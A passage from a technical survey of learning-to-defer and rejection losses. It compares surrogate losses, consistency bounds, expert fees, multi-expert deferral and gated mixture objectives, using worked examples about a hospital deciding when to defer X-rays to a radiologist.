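This gives $0.474+0.064=0.538$ for the shared case. With 0-1 costs, the loss is the error rate of a system that picks its action at random according to the softmax outputs. The loss is consistent because the action with the highest output has $p_a\ge 1/n$, so the excess cost of always taking that action is at most $n$ times the excess loss.

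The expected cost is not convex. It never exceeds the largest cost, and a convex function that is bounded above along an entire line must be constant on that line.

In practice, training on the expected cost would barely correct the network's worst mistakes, because the gradient there is tiny. Its entry for logit $i$ is $p_i\big(c(i)-L_{\text{exp}}\big)$. Suppose the network is confidently wrong about the pneumonia image, with logits of 10, 0, 0 and 0. The expected cost is 0.9999, almost the worst possible, but the derivative for the pneumonia logit is about −0.00005, compared with −0.9999 for $L_{CE}$.

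Gradient descent on the expected cost can also stop at a poor local minimum. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, two labels, and a single measurement $x$ for each patient, and the pneumonia logit minus the normal logit is $wx$. 30% of patients have pneumonia and $x=10$, and 70% are healthy and have $x=1$. A negative $w$ predicts "normal" for every patient and is wrong on 30% of cases, while a positive $w$ predicts "pneumonia" for every patient and is wrong on 70%. Training from $w=0$ stops at $w=0.27$, where the expected cost is 0.416. A large negative $w$ would bring it close to 0.3.

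Cross-entropy does no better here, since its only minimum is at $w=0.19$, which also answers "pneumonia" for everyone.

Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, studied the expected cost in the equivalent form of an expected reward to be maximised. They showed that it has plateaus and, in the worst case, exponentially many local optima. They then added an entropy term, which favours spreading the outputs over several actions. In terms of costs, the target becomes

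$$\sum_i p_i\,c(i)+\tau\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the added term. The best outputs are proportional to $\exp(-\bar c_i/\tau)$, so the cheapest action always has the largest output. For the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=0.6$, the best output for $\bot$ is 0.30 with $\tau=1$ and 0.70 with $\tau=0.1$.

Chen and colleagues also replaced this target with a convex surrogate calibrated to it, meaning that minimising the surrogate also minimises the target. According to a NeurIPS reviewer's summary, the surrogate is strongly convex, so it has a single global optimum. They also extended it to data that record rewards for only some of the actions. A hospital has similar data if its radiologist answered only some of the archived X-rays.

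Mozannar and Sontag call $\tilde L_{CE}$ a "simpler consistent alternative" to these surrogates. It is simpler because it has no $\tau$ to choose and ordinary cross-entropy code can compute it. It is convex but not strongly convex, because adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. Their CIFAR-10 comparison does not include Chen and colleagues' surrogate, so it does not show which of the two trains a better system.

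### Replacing the cross-entropy

The consistency proof uses very little about cross-entropy. Let $\phi(g,i)$ be any loss for ordinary classification with $n$ classes, where $i$ is the true class. The general template is

$$\tilde L_\phi(g,c)=\sum_i\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\,\phi(g,i),$$

and with the 0-1 costs of deferral it becomes $\phi(g,y)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g,\bot)$. Averaged over cases that look like $x$, the template equals

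$$\bar W(x)\sum_i p^*_i(x)\,\phi(g,i),\qquad p^*_i=\frac{\bar w_i}{\bar W}.$$

Apart from the factor $\bar W$, this is the expected value of $\phi$ in an ordinary classification problem whose class probabilities are $p^*$. If minimising $\phi$ gives the highest score to the most probable class, then minimising the template gives the highest score to the action with the largest $p^*_i$, which has the lowest expected cost. So $\phi$ has to be Bayes-consistent for ordinary classification with $n$ classes. If $\phi$ is convex, the template is too, because the weights are nonnegative.

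The condition excludes some familiar losses. One common multiclass hinge loss compares the true class with its strongest rival:

$$\phi(g,i)=\Big[1-g_i+\max_{j\neq i}g_j\Big]_+.$$

The Crammer-Singer hinge loss works when one class has a probability above 1/2. If none does, its expected value is lowest when all the scores are equal, so minimizing it doesn't favor any action. In deferral, $p^*_\bot=q/(1+q)$ never exceeds 1/2, even for a perfect expert, so a network trained with this loss would never learn a clear preference for deferring. For example, when $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=0.6$, equal scores give an expected loss of 1, and raising the score of $\bot$ by 1 increases it to $0.625\times2=1.25$.

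Several groups developed versions of the template. Charusaie and colleagues (2022) gave a broad family of losses for one expert, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong extended the construction to several experts. For rejection at a fixed cost, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* credits a 2022 paper by Cao, Cai and colleagues with constructing surrogates from any consistent multiclass loss.

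The expected cost also fits the template. With $\phi(g,i)=1-p_i$, the template equals $L_{\text{exp}}$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. On the shared case it is 1.538, which is 0.538 plus 1. Mao and colleagues describe a range of losses that connects it to cross-entropy,

$$\phi_s(g,i)=\frac{1-p_i^{\,s}}{s},$$

which approaches $-\log p_i$ as $s$ goes to 0. With $s<1$, the best outputs are proportional to $(p^*_i)^{1/(1-s)}$. The next table gives them for the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=0.6$. The last column gives the derivative for the pneumonia logit on the confidently wrong case with logits 10, 0, 0 and 0.

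| $s$ | normal | pneumonia | effusion | $\bot$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.054 | 0.486 | −0.0067 |
| 1 (expected cost) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.00005 |

A larger $s$ separates the best action more clearly from the others, so a small error in the outputs is less likely to change the decision. But the loss is not convex when $s$ is positive, and confident mistakes are harder to correct during training.

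### One-vs-all as a worked example

A one-vs-all loss asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class. With the logistic loss $\psi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, the version for ordinary classification is

$$\phi(g,i)=\psi(g_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\psi(-g_j).$$

The one-vs-all logistic loss is minimised when $\sigma(g_i)$ equals the probability of class $i$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so it meets the condition and we can use it in the template. The resulting loss is consistent but clumsy, because when the expert is right, the copy labelled $y$ is a positive example for the true label and the copy labelled $\bot$ is a negative one. The optimal value of $\sigma(g_i)$ is then $\eta_i/(1+q)$.

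Verma and Nalisnick's 2022 loss asks each question only once. For 0-1 costs it is

$$L_{\text{OvA}}(g,c)=\sum_i\Big[(1-c(i))\,\psi(g_i)+c(i)\,\psi(-g_i)\Big].$$

The one-vs-all loss sums a binary logistic loss for each action, which trains the action's score to predict whether that action would be right. In the shared case, the targets for the four actions are no, yes, no and yes, and the terms are 2.13, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.20, which add up to 3.33. The loss is convex in the scores. Its expected value is minimized when $\sigma(g_i)=\eta_i(x)$ for each label and $\sigma(g_\bot)=q(x)$ for deferral, so choosing the action with the highest score gives the Bayes rule.

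These outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate of $q$ can't exceed 1 as it can with $L_{CE}$. The questions are also separate, so both scores rise when the classifier and the expert are both right. An argument like the one for $L_{CE}$ shows that the excess error is at most $\sqrt{e}$, where $e$ is the excess of $L_{\text{OvA}}$. If the system chooses the worse of two actions, the errors in its two estimates add up to at least the difference between the true probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the excess loss in terms of these errors.

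The best score under $\psi$ must increase strictly with the probability because the system compares scores with each other, whereas two-class classification needs only the right sign. The ordinary two-class hinge loss, $[1-t]_+$, has a best score of 1 when the probability is above 1/2 and −1 when it is below. With $\eta=(0.4,0.35,0.25)$ and $q=0.45$, all four scores would be −1, so comparing them would not identify the best option.

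Rejection at a fixed cost requires less of the loss than deferral to an expert. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of two-class cost-sensitive classifiers and justifies it for any classification-calibrated loss, meaning any loss whose minimizer has the correct sign. The sign is enough because of Chow's rule. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers only if some label has a probability above 0.8, and at most one label can. Each classifier therefore only has to determine whether its label's probability is above 0.8, and weighting the two kinds of mistake unequally puts the threshold there. When the system can defer to an expert, there is no fixed threshold to train against.

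### The same losses on a restricted model

All of these arguments assume that the scores can be any function of $x$. On the square with four clusters, linear scores can achieve zero error, but minimising $L_{CE}$ gives a system that is wrong on 40% of cases.

| Loss | Lowest value with linear scores | System error there |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$ | 1.887 | 40% |
| $L_{\text{OvA}}$ | 1.623 | 40% |
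| $L_{\text{hinge}}$ | 0 | 0% |
| $L_{\text{exp}}$ | 0 | 0% |
| $-\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\bot\big)$ | 0 | 0% |

$L_{\text{OvA}}$ fails for the same reason as $L_{CE}$, since it also asks about the labels on deferred cases.

On the left, $L_{\text{hinge}}$ is zero when the true label scores 1 and the other two actions score −0.5. On the right, it is zero when $\bot$ scores 2.5, the wrong label −0.5 and the true label −2. The true label can have a low score on the right because the loss penalises only high scores on costly actions. An error-free linear model can still have a positive hinge loss, because a costly action can have a positive score without having the highest one.

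The expected cost of any error-free model approaches zero as we multiply its logits by larger and larger constants. The last loss in the table does too. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proposed it in 2023, up to a constant factor. When the expert is right, this loss adds the outputs for $y$ and $\bot$ before taking the logarithm, so it depends only on their sum. On the shared case it is $-\log(0.174+0.287)=0.77$. The loss is not convex, so training may not reach the minimum.

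Mao and colleagues put both losses into one family by replacing the logarithm with other functions, including $1-u$, which gives exactly $L_{\text{exp}}$. For one expert, they prove that the losses in this family have realizable consistency, provided that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the model class, as it does for linear models.

### Costs that change during training

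In the 2020 reduction, the expert's answers are fixed, so the archive determines every cost before training starts. In adaptive inference, a system chooses among models of different sizes to save computation, and those models may still be training. The cost of sending a case to a model then changes as the model improves, so weights computed from the costs in advance would soon be out of date.

Liu and colleagues keep the cost-sensitive formulation but use a different loss. Their system has $T$ classifiers, and using classifier $t$ costs a fee $c_t$ in addition to 1 for a wrong answer. A router gives classifier $t$ a probability $\tilde r_t(x)$, and the loss is

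$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t(x)\left(\sum_{k\neq y}\Big[v_{t,k}+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big]_+ +\frac{K}{K-1}\,c_t\right),$$

where $v_{t,k}$ is classifier $t$'s score for label $k$, and each classifier's scores sum to zero. The inner sum is the hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba, and the outer one is an expected cost over the router's choices. The factor on the fee puts the two on the same scale. The lowest expected hinge loss for $K$ labels is $K/(K-1)$ times the lowest error, so with three labels, an error of 0.5 and a fee of 0.05, the bracket comes to $1.5\times0.55$.

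Liu and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most $T(K-1)$ times the excess loss. The factor $K-1$ matches the bound derived above for a hinge loss over $K$ labels, and $T$ matches the bound for an expected cost over $T$ choices. The objective as a whole is non-convex because it multiplies the router's probabilities by the classifiers' losses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hinge can be harder to optimise than a logarithmic loss.

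They tested it on grade-school maths problems, using small classifiers that read the answers of three Llama 3 models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters. As the fees for the two larger models rose from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.1 and 0.2, the router sent more questions to the smallest model. That model's accuracy on the questions it received fell as they became harder, while the two larger models stayed above 90% on theirs.

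## Fees, reweighting and several experts

$L_{CE}$ fits a hospital with one radiologist who costs nothing to consult. Many hospitals pay for each consultation, and some have several radiologists or models. The general loss $\tilde L_{CE}$ handles these situations by changing the weights, which alone determine the deferral rule. The consistency proof showed that the best action has the largest average weight over the cases that look like $x$, and that dividing these averages by their sum gives the optimal softmax outputs.

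### A constant cost for not answering

Suppose the hospital does not model an expert and assigns a fixed cost $c$, between 0 and 1, to each case the classifier declines to answer. The loss puts weight 1 on the true label and $1-c$ on $\bot$. Given $x$, the average weight is $\eta_i(x)$ for label $i$ and $1-c$ for $\bot$, so the system declines when $1-c\ge\max_y\eta_y(x)$, which is Chow's rule. With $c=0.2$ and $\eta=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, it declines because 0.8 exceeds 0.7.

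At the minimum of the loss, the output for $\bot$ is $(1-c)/(2-c)$ for every image, or about 0.44 when $c=0.2$, so it carries no information about the image. The hospital can change $c$ after training because the label outputs still give the class probabilities.

Researchers already knew how to threshold a classifier's confidence. What Ni and colleagues could not find in 2019 was a consistent multiclass loss that trains a classifier and a separate rejector together, as Cortes and colleagues had done for two labels. A natural extension of the two-label loss shows the difficulty. Give the rejector a score $t$, reject when $t\le0$, and compare the true label with each wrong one:

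$$\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\Big(\frac{t-g_y+g_i}{2}\Big)+c\,\exp(-\beta t).$$

For a fixed $t$, the best label scores are $g_i=\log\eta_i$. The expected value of the first term is then $e^{t/2}S$, with

$$S=2\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{\eta_i\eta_j},$$

and the best $t$ is positive exactly when $S<2\beta c$. With two labels, $S$ depends only on the larger class probability, so the constant $\beta=\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ puts the cut in the right place.

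This fails with three labels. Let $c=0.3$, so that the system should answer when the top probability is above 0.7. An image with $\eta=(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ has $S=1.33$, and one with $\eta=(0.6,0.4,0)$ has $S=0.98$. The system should answer the first and reject the second, but any $\beta$ that makes it answer the first also makes it answer the second. Ni and colleagues proved a general version of this. According to a reviewer's summary published by NeurIPS (2019), they gave necessary and sufficient conditions for such losses to be calibrated and showed that two natural exponential losses violate the necessary condition.

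The softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag solved the multiclass problem without a separate score $t$, but left open whether the original two-function form could have a consistent loss. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) proved consistency bounds for several families of two-function losses.

### A fee on top of the expert's error

Now suppose the radiologist charges a fee $c$ per image, in the same units as an error, so that deferring costs $c$ when she is right and $1+c$ when she is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag allow for such a fee, which may depend on the image, and remark that it fits easily into their analysis. They don't write out the weights, and it is easy to get them wrong. For a fee of at most 1 they are:

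| Action | Cost, expert right | Weight, expert right | Cost, expert wrong | Weight, expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true label | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1+c$ |
| each wrong label | 1 | 0 | 1 | $c$ |
| $\bot$ | $c$ | $1-c$ | $1+c$ | 0 |

When the expert is wrong, deferring is the most expensive action, and even a wrong label beats it by $c$. The loss is therefore $-\log p_y-(1-c)\log p_\bot$ when she is right and

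$$-\log p_y-c\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i$$

when she is wrong. Label $i$ has an average weight of $\eta_i+c(1-q)$, because every label gains $c$ whenever the expert is wrong. The average weight of $\bot$ is $q(1-c)$. The system defers when

$$q-qc\ \ge\ \max_y\eta_y+c-cq, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q-c\ \ge\ \max_y\eta_y.$$

With a fee $c$ for consulting the expert, the system should defer when $q-c\ge\max_y\eta_y$. Multiplying the deferral term in $L_{CE}$ by $1-c$ when the expert is right, with the other terms unchanged, does not give this rule. The average weights become $\eta_i$ and $q(1-c)$, so the system defers when $q(1-c)\ge\max_y\eta_y$. For example, if $q=0.8$, $c=0.2$ and the top class probability is 0.62, the system defers because $q(1-c)=0.64$. Deferring has an expected loss of $0.2+0.2=0.4$, the fee plus the expert's error rate, while answering has an expected loss of 0.38.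 The correct rule is to answer, since $q-c=0.6$ is below 0.62.

The shortcut charges the fee only when the expert is right, so it undercharges by $c(1-q)$ on average. It makes mistakes only on images whose top probability exceeds $q-c$ by no more than that amount, so the mistakes add little loss when the expert is good and the fee is small. But with $q=0.5$ and $c=0.4$, it defers whenever the top probability is at most 0.3, while the correct threshold is 0.1.

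The same weights are correct if deferring costs $c$ when the expert is right and 1 when she is wrong. The weights on $\bot$ are then $1-c$ and 0, respectively, and the labels need no extra weight. Mozannar and Sontag use this cost, the larger of the fee and the error, in their appendix on two labels because it includes rejection at a constant cost as a special case.

Other papers rescale the costs so that none exceeds 1. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) divides the raw expert cost $\alpha_j\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]+\beta_j$ by $\max\{1,\alpha_j+\beta_j\}$, but keeps the cost of a classifier mistake at 1. With $\alpha_j=1$ and $\beta_j=c$, an expert who is wrong costs 1 and an expert who is right costs $c/(1+c)$. The weight on $\bot$ is then $1/(1+c)$ when the expert is right and 0 otherwise.

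| Cost of deferring (expert right / wrong) | Defer when $\max_y\eta_y$ is at most | Value for $q=0.8$, $c=0.2$ | Decision at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ / $1+c$ (additive fee) | $q-c$ | 0.600 | answer |
| $c$ / $1$ (larger of fee and error) | $q(1-c)$ | 0.640 | defer |
| $\frac{c}{1+c}$ / $1$ (Dang and colleagues) | $\frac{q}{1+c}$ | 0.667 | defer |

Each row is optimal for its own costs. But rescaling only the expert's side changes how much her mistakes count relative to the classifier's, so a hospital that counts every misdiagnosis equally and also pays the fee needs the first row.

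*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* avoids the problem by subtracting every cost from one fixed bound $C_0$. For the hospital, the bound would be $1+c$, which gives weights of $1+c$ on the true label, $c$ on each wrong one, and 1 or 0 on $\bot$. The rule is exact, but the larger constant flattens the optimal outputs. With 100 labels, $q=0.8$ and $c=0.2$, the average total weight is 21.8, against 5.64 for the weights in the first table.

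The hospital can account for a known fee $c$ after training instead of in the loss. It trains with plain $L_{CE}$, estimates $q-\max_y\eta_y$ from the outputs with the formula given earlier for ranking images, and defers when the estimate is at least $c$. This adds no weight to wrong labels, and the fee can change without retraining, but the decision then relies on the softmax model's fragile estimate of $q$.

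### Reweighting the cases that the expert gets right

Mozannar and Sontag also offer a weight $\alpha\ge0$ on the label term when the expert is right:

$$L_{CE}^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_\bot.$$

A value below 1 tells the network to spend less effort on cases that the expert can handle. It also changes the rule. Let $a_i(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right when the true label is $i$, so that $q=\sum_i\eta_ia_i$. The average weight of label $i$ is

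$$\eta_i\big(1-(1-\alpha)\,a_i\big),$$

and the average weight of $\bot$ is still $q$. Unless $\alpha=1$, the label weights depend on what the expert is good at.

Suppose there are two classes with $\eta=(0.55,0.45)$, and the expert is right on 30% of class 1 and never on class 2. Then $q=0.165$, and the system should answer with class 1.

| $\alpha$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | $\bot$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
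| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.165 | class 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.450 | 0.165 | class 1 |
| 0 | 0.385 | 0.450 | 0.165 | class 2 |

With $\alpha=0$, the expert's successes remove part of the evidence for class 1, so the model predicts the wrong class. The prediction switches to class 1 at an $\alpha$ of about 0.39.

The deferral decision goes wrong too. If the expert is equally accurate on every class, the system defers when

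$$\max_y\eta_y\ \le\ \frac{q}{1-(1-\alpha)\,q}.$$

For an expert who is right half of the time, this threshold is 1 with $\alpha=0$, so the system defers even images the classifier is certain about. With $\alpha=2$ the threshold is 1/3, and the system keeps images that it should defer. For any $\alpha\neq1$ and any $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, some possible top probabilities lie between the threshold and $q$, where the system decides wrongly, so the loss is consistent only when $\alpha=1$.

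When $\alpha=0$, every training case has a total weight of 1, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on relabelled data, in which $\bot$ replaces the true label wherever the expert was right. At the minimum, $p_\bot$ equals $q$, and the output for label $i$ is the probability that the true label is $i$ and the expert is wrong.

A limited model may still gain from this, because the cases it ought to defer have less influence on its label scores. The square with four clusters, where linear logits trained with $L_{CE}$ are wrong on 40% of cases, can be solved exactly for every $\alpha$. On the left-hand side, where the system ought to answer, the true label's share of the label outputs is $(1+\alpha)/(1+4\alpha)$, so the predicted labels on that side are correct whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/2.

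| $\alpha$ | Left: true label | Left: wrong label | Left: $\bot$ | Right: top label | Right: $\bot$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.455 | 0.111 | 0.833 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, the default rule defers every case, for an error of 20%. The score $g_\bot-\max_y g_y$ is 0.22 on the left and 2.01 on the right, so raising the deferral threshold from 0 to 1 eliminates all errors. With $\alpha=1$, no threshold brings the error below 20%, because the classifier's labels on the left are wrong.

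Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning both $\alpha$ and the threshold. They split the training data, for example 80 to 20, and train on the larger part with $\alpha=1$ or with plain cross-entropy. Then they fine-tune on the smaller part for each $\alpha$ on a grid from 0 to 10 and pick the $\alpha$ and threshold with the best system performance on validation data. On their simulated two-group data with linear models, $\alpha=0$ did best. A large network with plenty of data gains less from an $\alpha$ other than 1, and the resulting rule is still inconsistent.

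### Several experts

With $J$ experts, the network gets one deferral output $\bot_j$ for each. Deferring to expert $j$ costs 0 if her answer $m_j$ is right and 1 otherwise, so the loss becomes

$$-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{\bot_j}.$$

The average weights are $\eta_i$ for the labels and $q_j$, the probability that expert $j$ is right, for the deferral outputs. The optimal outputs are these weights divided by their sum, $1+\sum_jq_j$. The system picks the largest output, which is the best rule.

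Mao and colleagues derive the same loss from an identity. For costs $c_j$ between 0 and 1, the system's cost equals the error on the true label, plus an error of weight $1-c_j$ for each expert the system did not choose, minus a term that doesn't depend on the network. Replacing each error with a surrogate loss gives a weight of 1 on the true label and $1-c_j$ on each expert. With additive fees $\beta_j$ on top of 0-1 errors, some costs exceed 1, so the weights become $1+\max_j\beta_j$ minus each cost, which keeps them nonnegative. The system then compares the class probabilities with $q_j-\beta_j$.

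The margins shrink as the denominator grows. For the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, if all experts have $q_j=0.6$, the extra experts do not change the right decision.

| Experts | Denominator | normal | each $\bot_j$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.179 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.014 |

Suppose training leaves the output for "normal" 0.02 too high and every deferral output 0.02 too low. With one expert, the system still defers. With three, the output for "normal" is 0.199 and the highest deferral output is 0.194, so the system answers instead. The logit gap is 0.18 in every row, so how much adding experts hurts depends on whether training errors are closer to a fixed size in the outputs or in the logits.

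Published guarantees for this loss, including the one from Mao and colleagues, have constants that grow with the number of experts. The growth comes from the proofs, since the earlier bound of $2\sqrt e$, where $e$ is the excess loss, was derived using only two actions and holds for any number of experts. That bound doesn't show how hard it is to make $e$ small by training.

That is where Montreuil and colleagues direct their criticism. If $n$ experts are right on a case, the gradient for logit $i$ is

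$$(1+n)\,p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y]-\mathbb{1}[i=\bot_j\text{ for a correct expert }j],$$

and the largest curvature of the loss can reach $(1+n)/2$. When six out of eight experts are right, the case has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary cross-entropy. If the network already gives the true label an output of 0.9, the gradient for its logit is $7\times0.9-1=5.3$, which pushes the correct answer down hard. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on images where the choice between answering and deferring hardly matters.

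Montreuil and colleagues then review the repairs others have proposed and find a new fault in each. One of these, PiCCE, is a loss that rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, which caps the total weight at 2. But the gradient for any other correct expert is $2p_{\bot_j}$, which is positive, so training lowers that expert's score. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score keeps getting the reward, and a rare specialist may never get a case.

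The 2025 loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in the version that equals the expected cost, has the weak gradient on confident mistakes described earlier. It also doesn't distinguish a good expert from a mediocre one when both are right. The asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues estimates the right probabilities but lets the experts' errors affect the label scores. The one-vs-all loss avoids this, but its class estimates may not sum to 1 during training.

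Their own loss separates the two estimation problems:

$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big],\qquad t_j=\mathbb{1}[m_j=y].$$

Here $p$ is a softmax over the $K$ labels only, $u_j$ is a separate sigmoid output for expert $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the experts' total weight. The system answers when $\max_yp_y\ge\max_ju_j$ and otherwise defers to the expert with the largest $u_j$. The minimiser is $p=\eta$ and $u_j=q_j$. Adding an expert does not change the gradients of the label logits.

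With one expert, this is the confidence-score method with both models in a single network, and it has the same weakness. On the four-cluster square with linear logits, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 on the left, where the estimated probability that the expert is right is 0.5. The system answers wrongly on 40% of cases, as it does with $L_{CE}$. Separate outputs fix a problem of training with many experts, but they don't make the classifier adapt to those experts.

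Experiments by Montreuil and colleagues support the first half of this. On simulated data with 24 largely redundant experts, their loss had an excess error of 0.0002, compared with 0.348 for the softmax loss with one term per correct expert. On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 redundant simulated experts, their system's accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 91.9%, while the asymmetric softmax fell from 86.0% to 78.3%. A plain classifier with no experts reached about 91%, so deferring raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point with their loss and lowered it with the others. On a forest-cover dataset with five pretrained models as experts, their system reached 93.4% and the plain classifier 92.9%, although a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points.

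### Routing among fixed models

If the classifier is already trained, it can be treated as another expert, so the only remaining choice is which model to use. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) study this two-stage setting in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, where a router $r$ chooses one of $n_e$ fixed models. Their loss is $\sum_k(1-c_k)\,\ell(r,x,k)$, where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss over the models, such as cross-entropy. Given $x$, the expected weight on model $k$ is $1-\mathbb{E}[c_k\mid x]$, so the best router picks the model with the lowest expected cost.

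The constant that costs are subtracted from matters more here than in learning to defer. In learning to defer, the labels are among the actions and a wrong label always costs 1, so the largest cost of a case is at least 1. Here the actions are only models, so every action costs 0 when every model is right. The 2020 formula subtracts each cost from the largest cost of the case, which gives every model a weight of 0 and drops the case. Subtracting from 1 instead gives every model a weight of 1, so the case gets the largest possible total weight even though every choice is equally good.

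The 2020 formula needs the cost of every model on every training case, which is expensive when the models are large language models. DeSalvo and colleagues instead query at most one model per case. Their algorithm picks a model uniformly at random and queries it with a probability that reflects how much the routers still under consideration disagree about that model's term in the loss. It then divides each observed term by the probability of observing it, which makes the estimated loss correct on average. With four models and a query probability of 1/2, for example, an observed term counts eight times. In their experiments, the routers matched the accuracy of full training with fewer than 40% of the queries. Because the method sees at most one cost per case, it can't determine the largest cost and has to use a fixed constant instead.

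A fixed constant combined with missing costs makes the estimates noisy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* measures the effect for a system that chooses an expert and also a source of advice to give her, such as retrieved documents. It treats every pair of expert and source as one action, with weight $C-c$ for a fixed bound $C$ and the pair's cost $c$. Suppose the training data contain a given source with probability $\rho$, and let $Z$ be 1 when the pair errs and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ records, the variance of the estimated cost, multiplied by $n$, is

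$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\rho}+\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big)\big(C-\mathbb{E}[c]\big)^2.$$

For an error rate of 0.2, total fees of 0.2, $C=1.5$ and $\rho=1/2$, the first term is 0.32 and the second is 1.21. With complete data the total would be 0.16. Most of the noise comes from the constant, and that noise remains even if the pair never makes a mistake.

The paper solves this by taking the fees out of the loss. It picks one expert without advice as a reference, because her errors are visible on every record, and learns how often each pair of expert and advice errs when the reference is right and when she is wrong. If the reference fails on 20% of similar inputs and a pair's error rates in those two cases are 0.1 and 0.6, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. The system then adds each pair's known fee to its error rate and chooses the pair with the lowest total. On FEVER,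 a fact-checking dataset, and on a second task about acquiring sensitive features, this method with complete training data had the lowest average loss on development data at every fee tested.

Dang and colleagues apply the reduction while the system is in use. Cases arrive one at a time, the available experts change, and the softmax runs over only the labels and those experts. The system learns only whether its chosen action was right, so it occasionally picks one at random. They prove that the total excess cost over $T$ cases grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the average excess per case shrinks towards zero. The guarantee covers linear scores and assumes that the surrogate has no minimizability gap, but on the four-cluster square, linear scores have a gap of 0.673 for $L_{CE}$.

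## Mixture-of-experts objectives for deferral

The losses so far put deferral into the same set of scores as the labels. An earlier objective, from 2018, instead uses one part of the network to predict the label and another, the gate, to give the probability of deferring. $L_{CE}$ finds the best rule when the model can be any function but may miss it when the model is restricted, while the reverse is true for the main version of the gated objective.

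### A gate between two predictors

In a mixture of experts, several models each make a prediction and a learned gate decides how much weight each prediction gets. Madras and colleagues adapted this design to deferral in binary classification. Their two experts are a model and a human decision-maker. Training cannot change the human, so it updates only the model and the gate.

Let $a$ be the probability that the model gives to the true label of a case, and $b$ the probability that the human gives to it. If a switch $s$ is 0 when the model answers and 1 when the human does, the log loss of the system is $-(1-s)\log a-s\log b$. A switch has no useful gradient, so the network outputs a probability $\pi(x)$ instead, and $s$ is a coin that lands on 1 with that probability. Averaging over the coin gives

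$$L_{\text{gate}}=-(1-\pi(x))\log a-\pi(x)\log b.$$

After training, the system defers when $\pi(x)>0.5$.

Suppose that on a pneumonia image the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.3 and the radiologist gives it 0.8. Their log losses are 1.204 and 0.223, and with a deferral probability of $\pi=0.4$ the objective is $0.6\times1.204+0.4\times0.223=0.812$. The derivative with respect to the gate's logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the radiologist's loss minus the model's, which is $0.24\times(-0.981)=-0.235$, so a training step raises the probability of deferring. The gradient for the model's own logits is the usual cross-entropy gradient times $1-\pi$. Cases that the gate sends to the radiologist therefore hardly affect the model, which is trained mainly on the rest.

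Another natural loss for a mixture is the log loss of the averaged probability, $-\log\big((1-\pi)a+\pi b\big)$, which is $-\log 0.5=0.693$ in the example. It never exceeds $L_{\text{gate}}$, because the logarithm is concave. Madras and colleagues average the logarithms instead, because only one of the two predictors answers each case. A 2023 loss described at the end of this section uses the log of the averaged probability.

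They also describe a simpler system in which the gate depends only on the model's output. The system takes a trained binary classifier, searches for two thresholds, and defers when the output falls between them. This is enough if the human is about equally good on all cases. If the human is reliable only on some kinds of case, the gate must also depend on $x$.

### Sampling, a stopped gradient and the expert's probabilities

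Madras and colleagues estimate the average over the coin by tossing it once per training example. The result of a toss is 0 or 1, which again blocks the gradient, so they use the Concrete relaxation, a technique from 2016 that replaces the toss with a smooth number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right).$$

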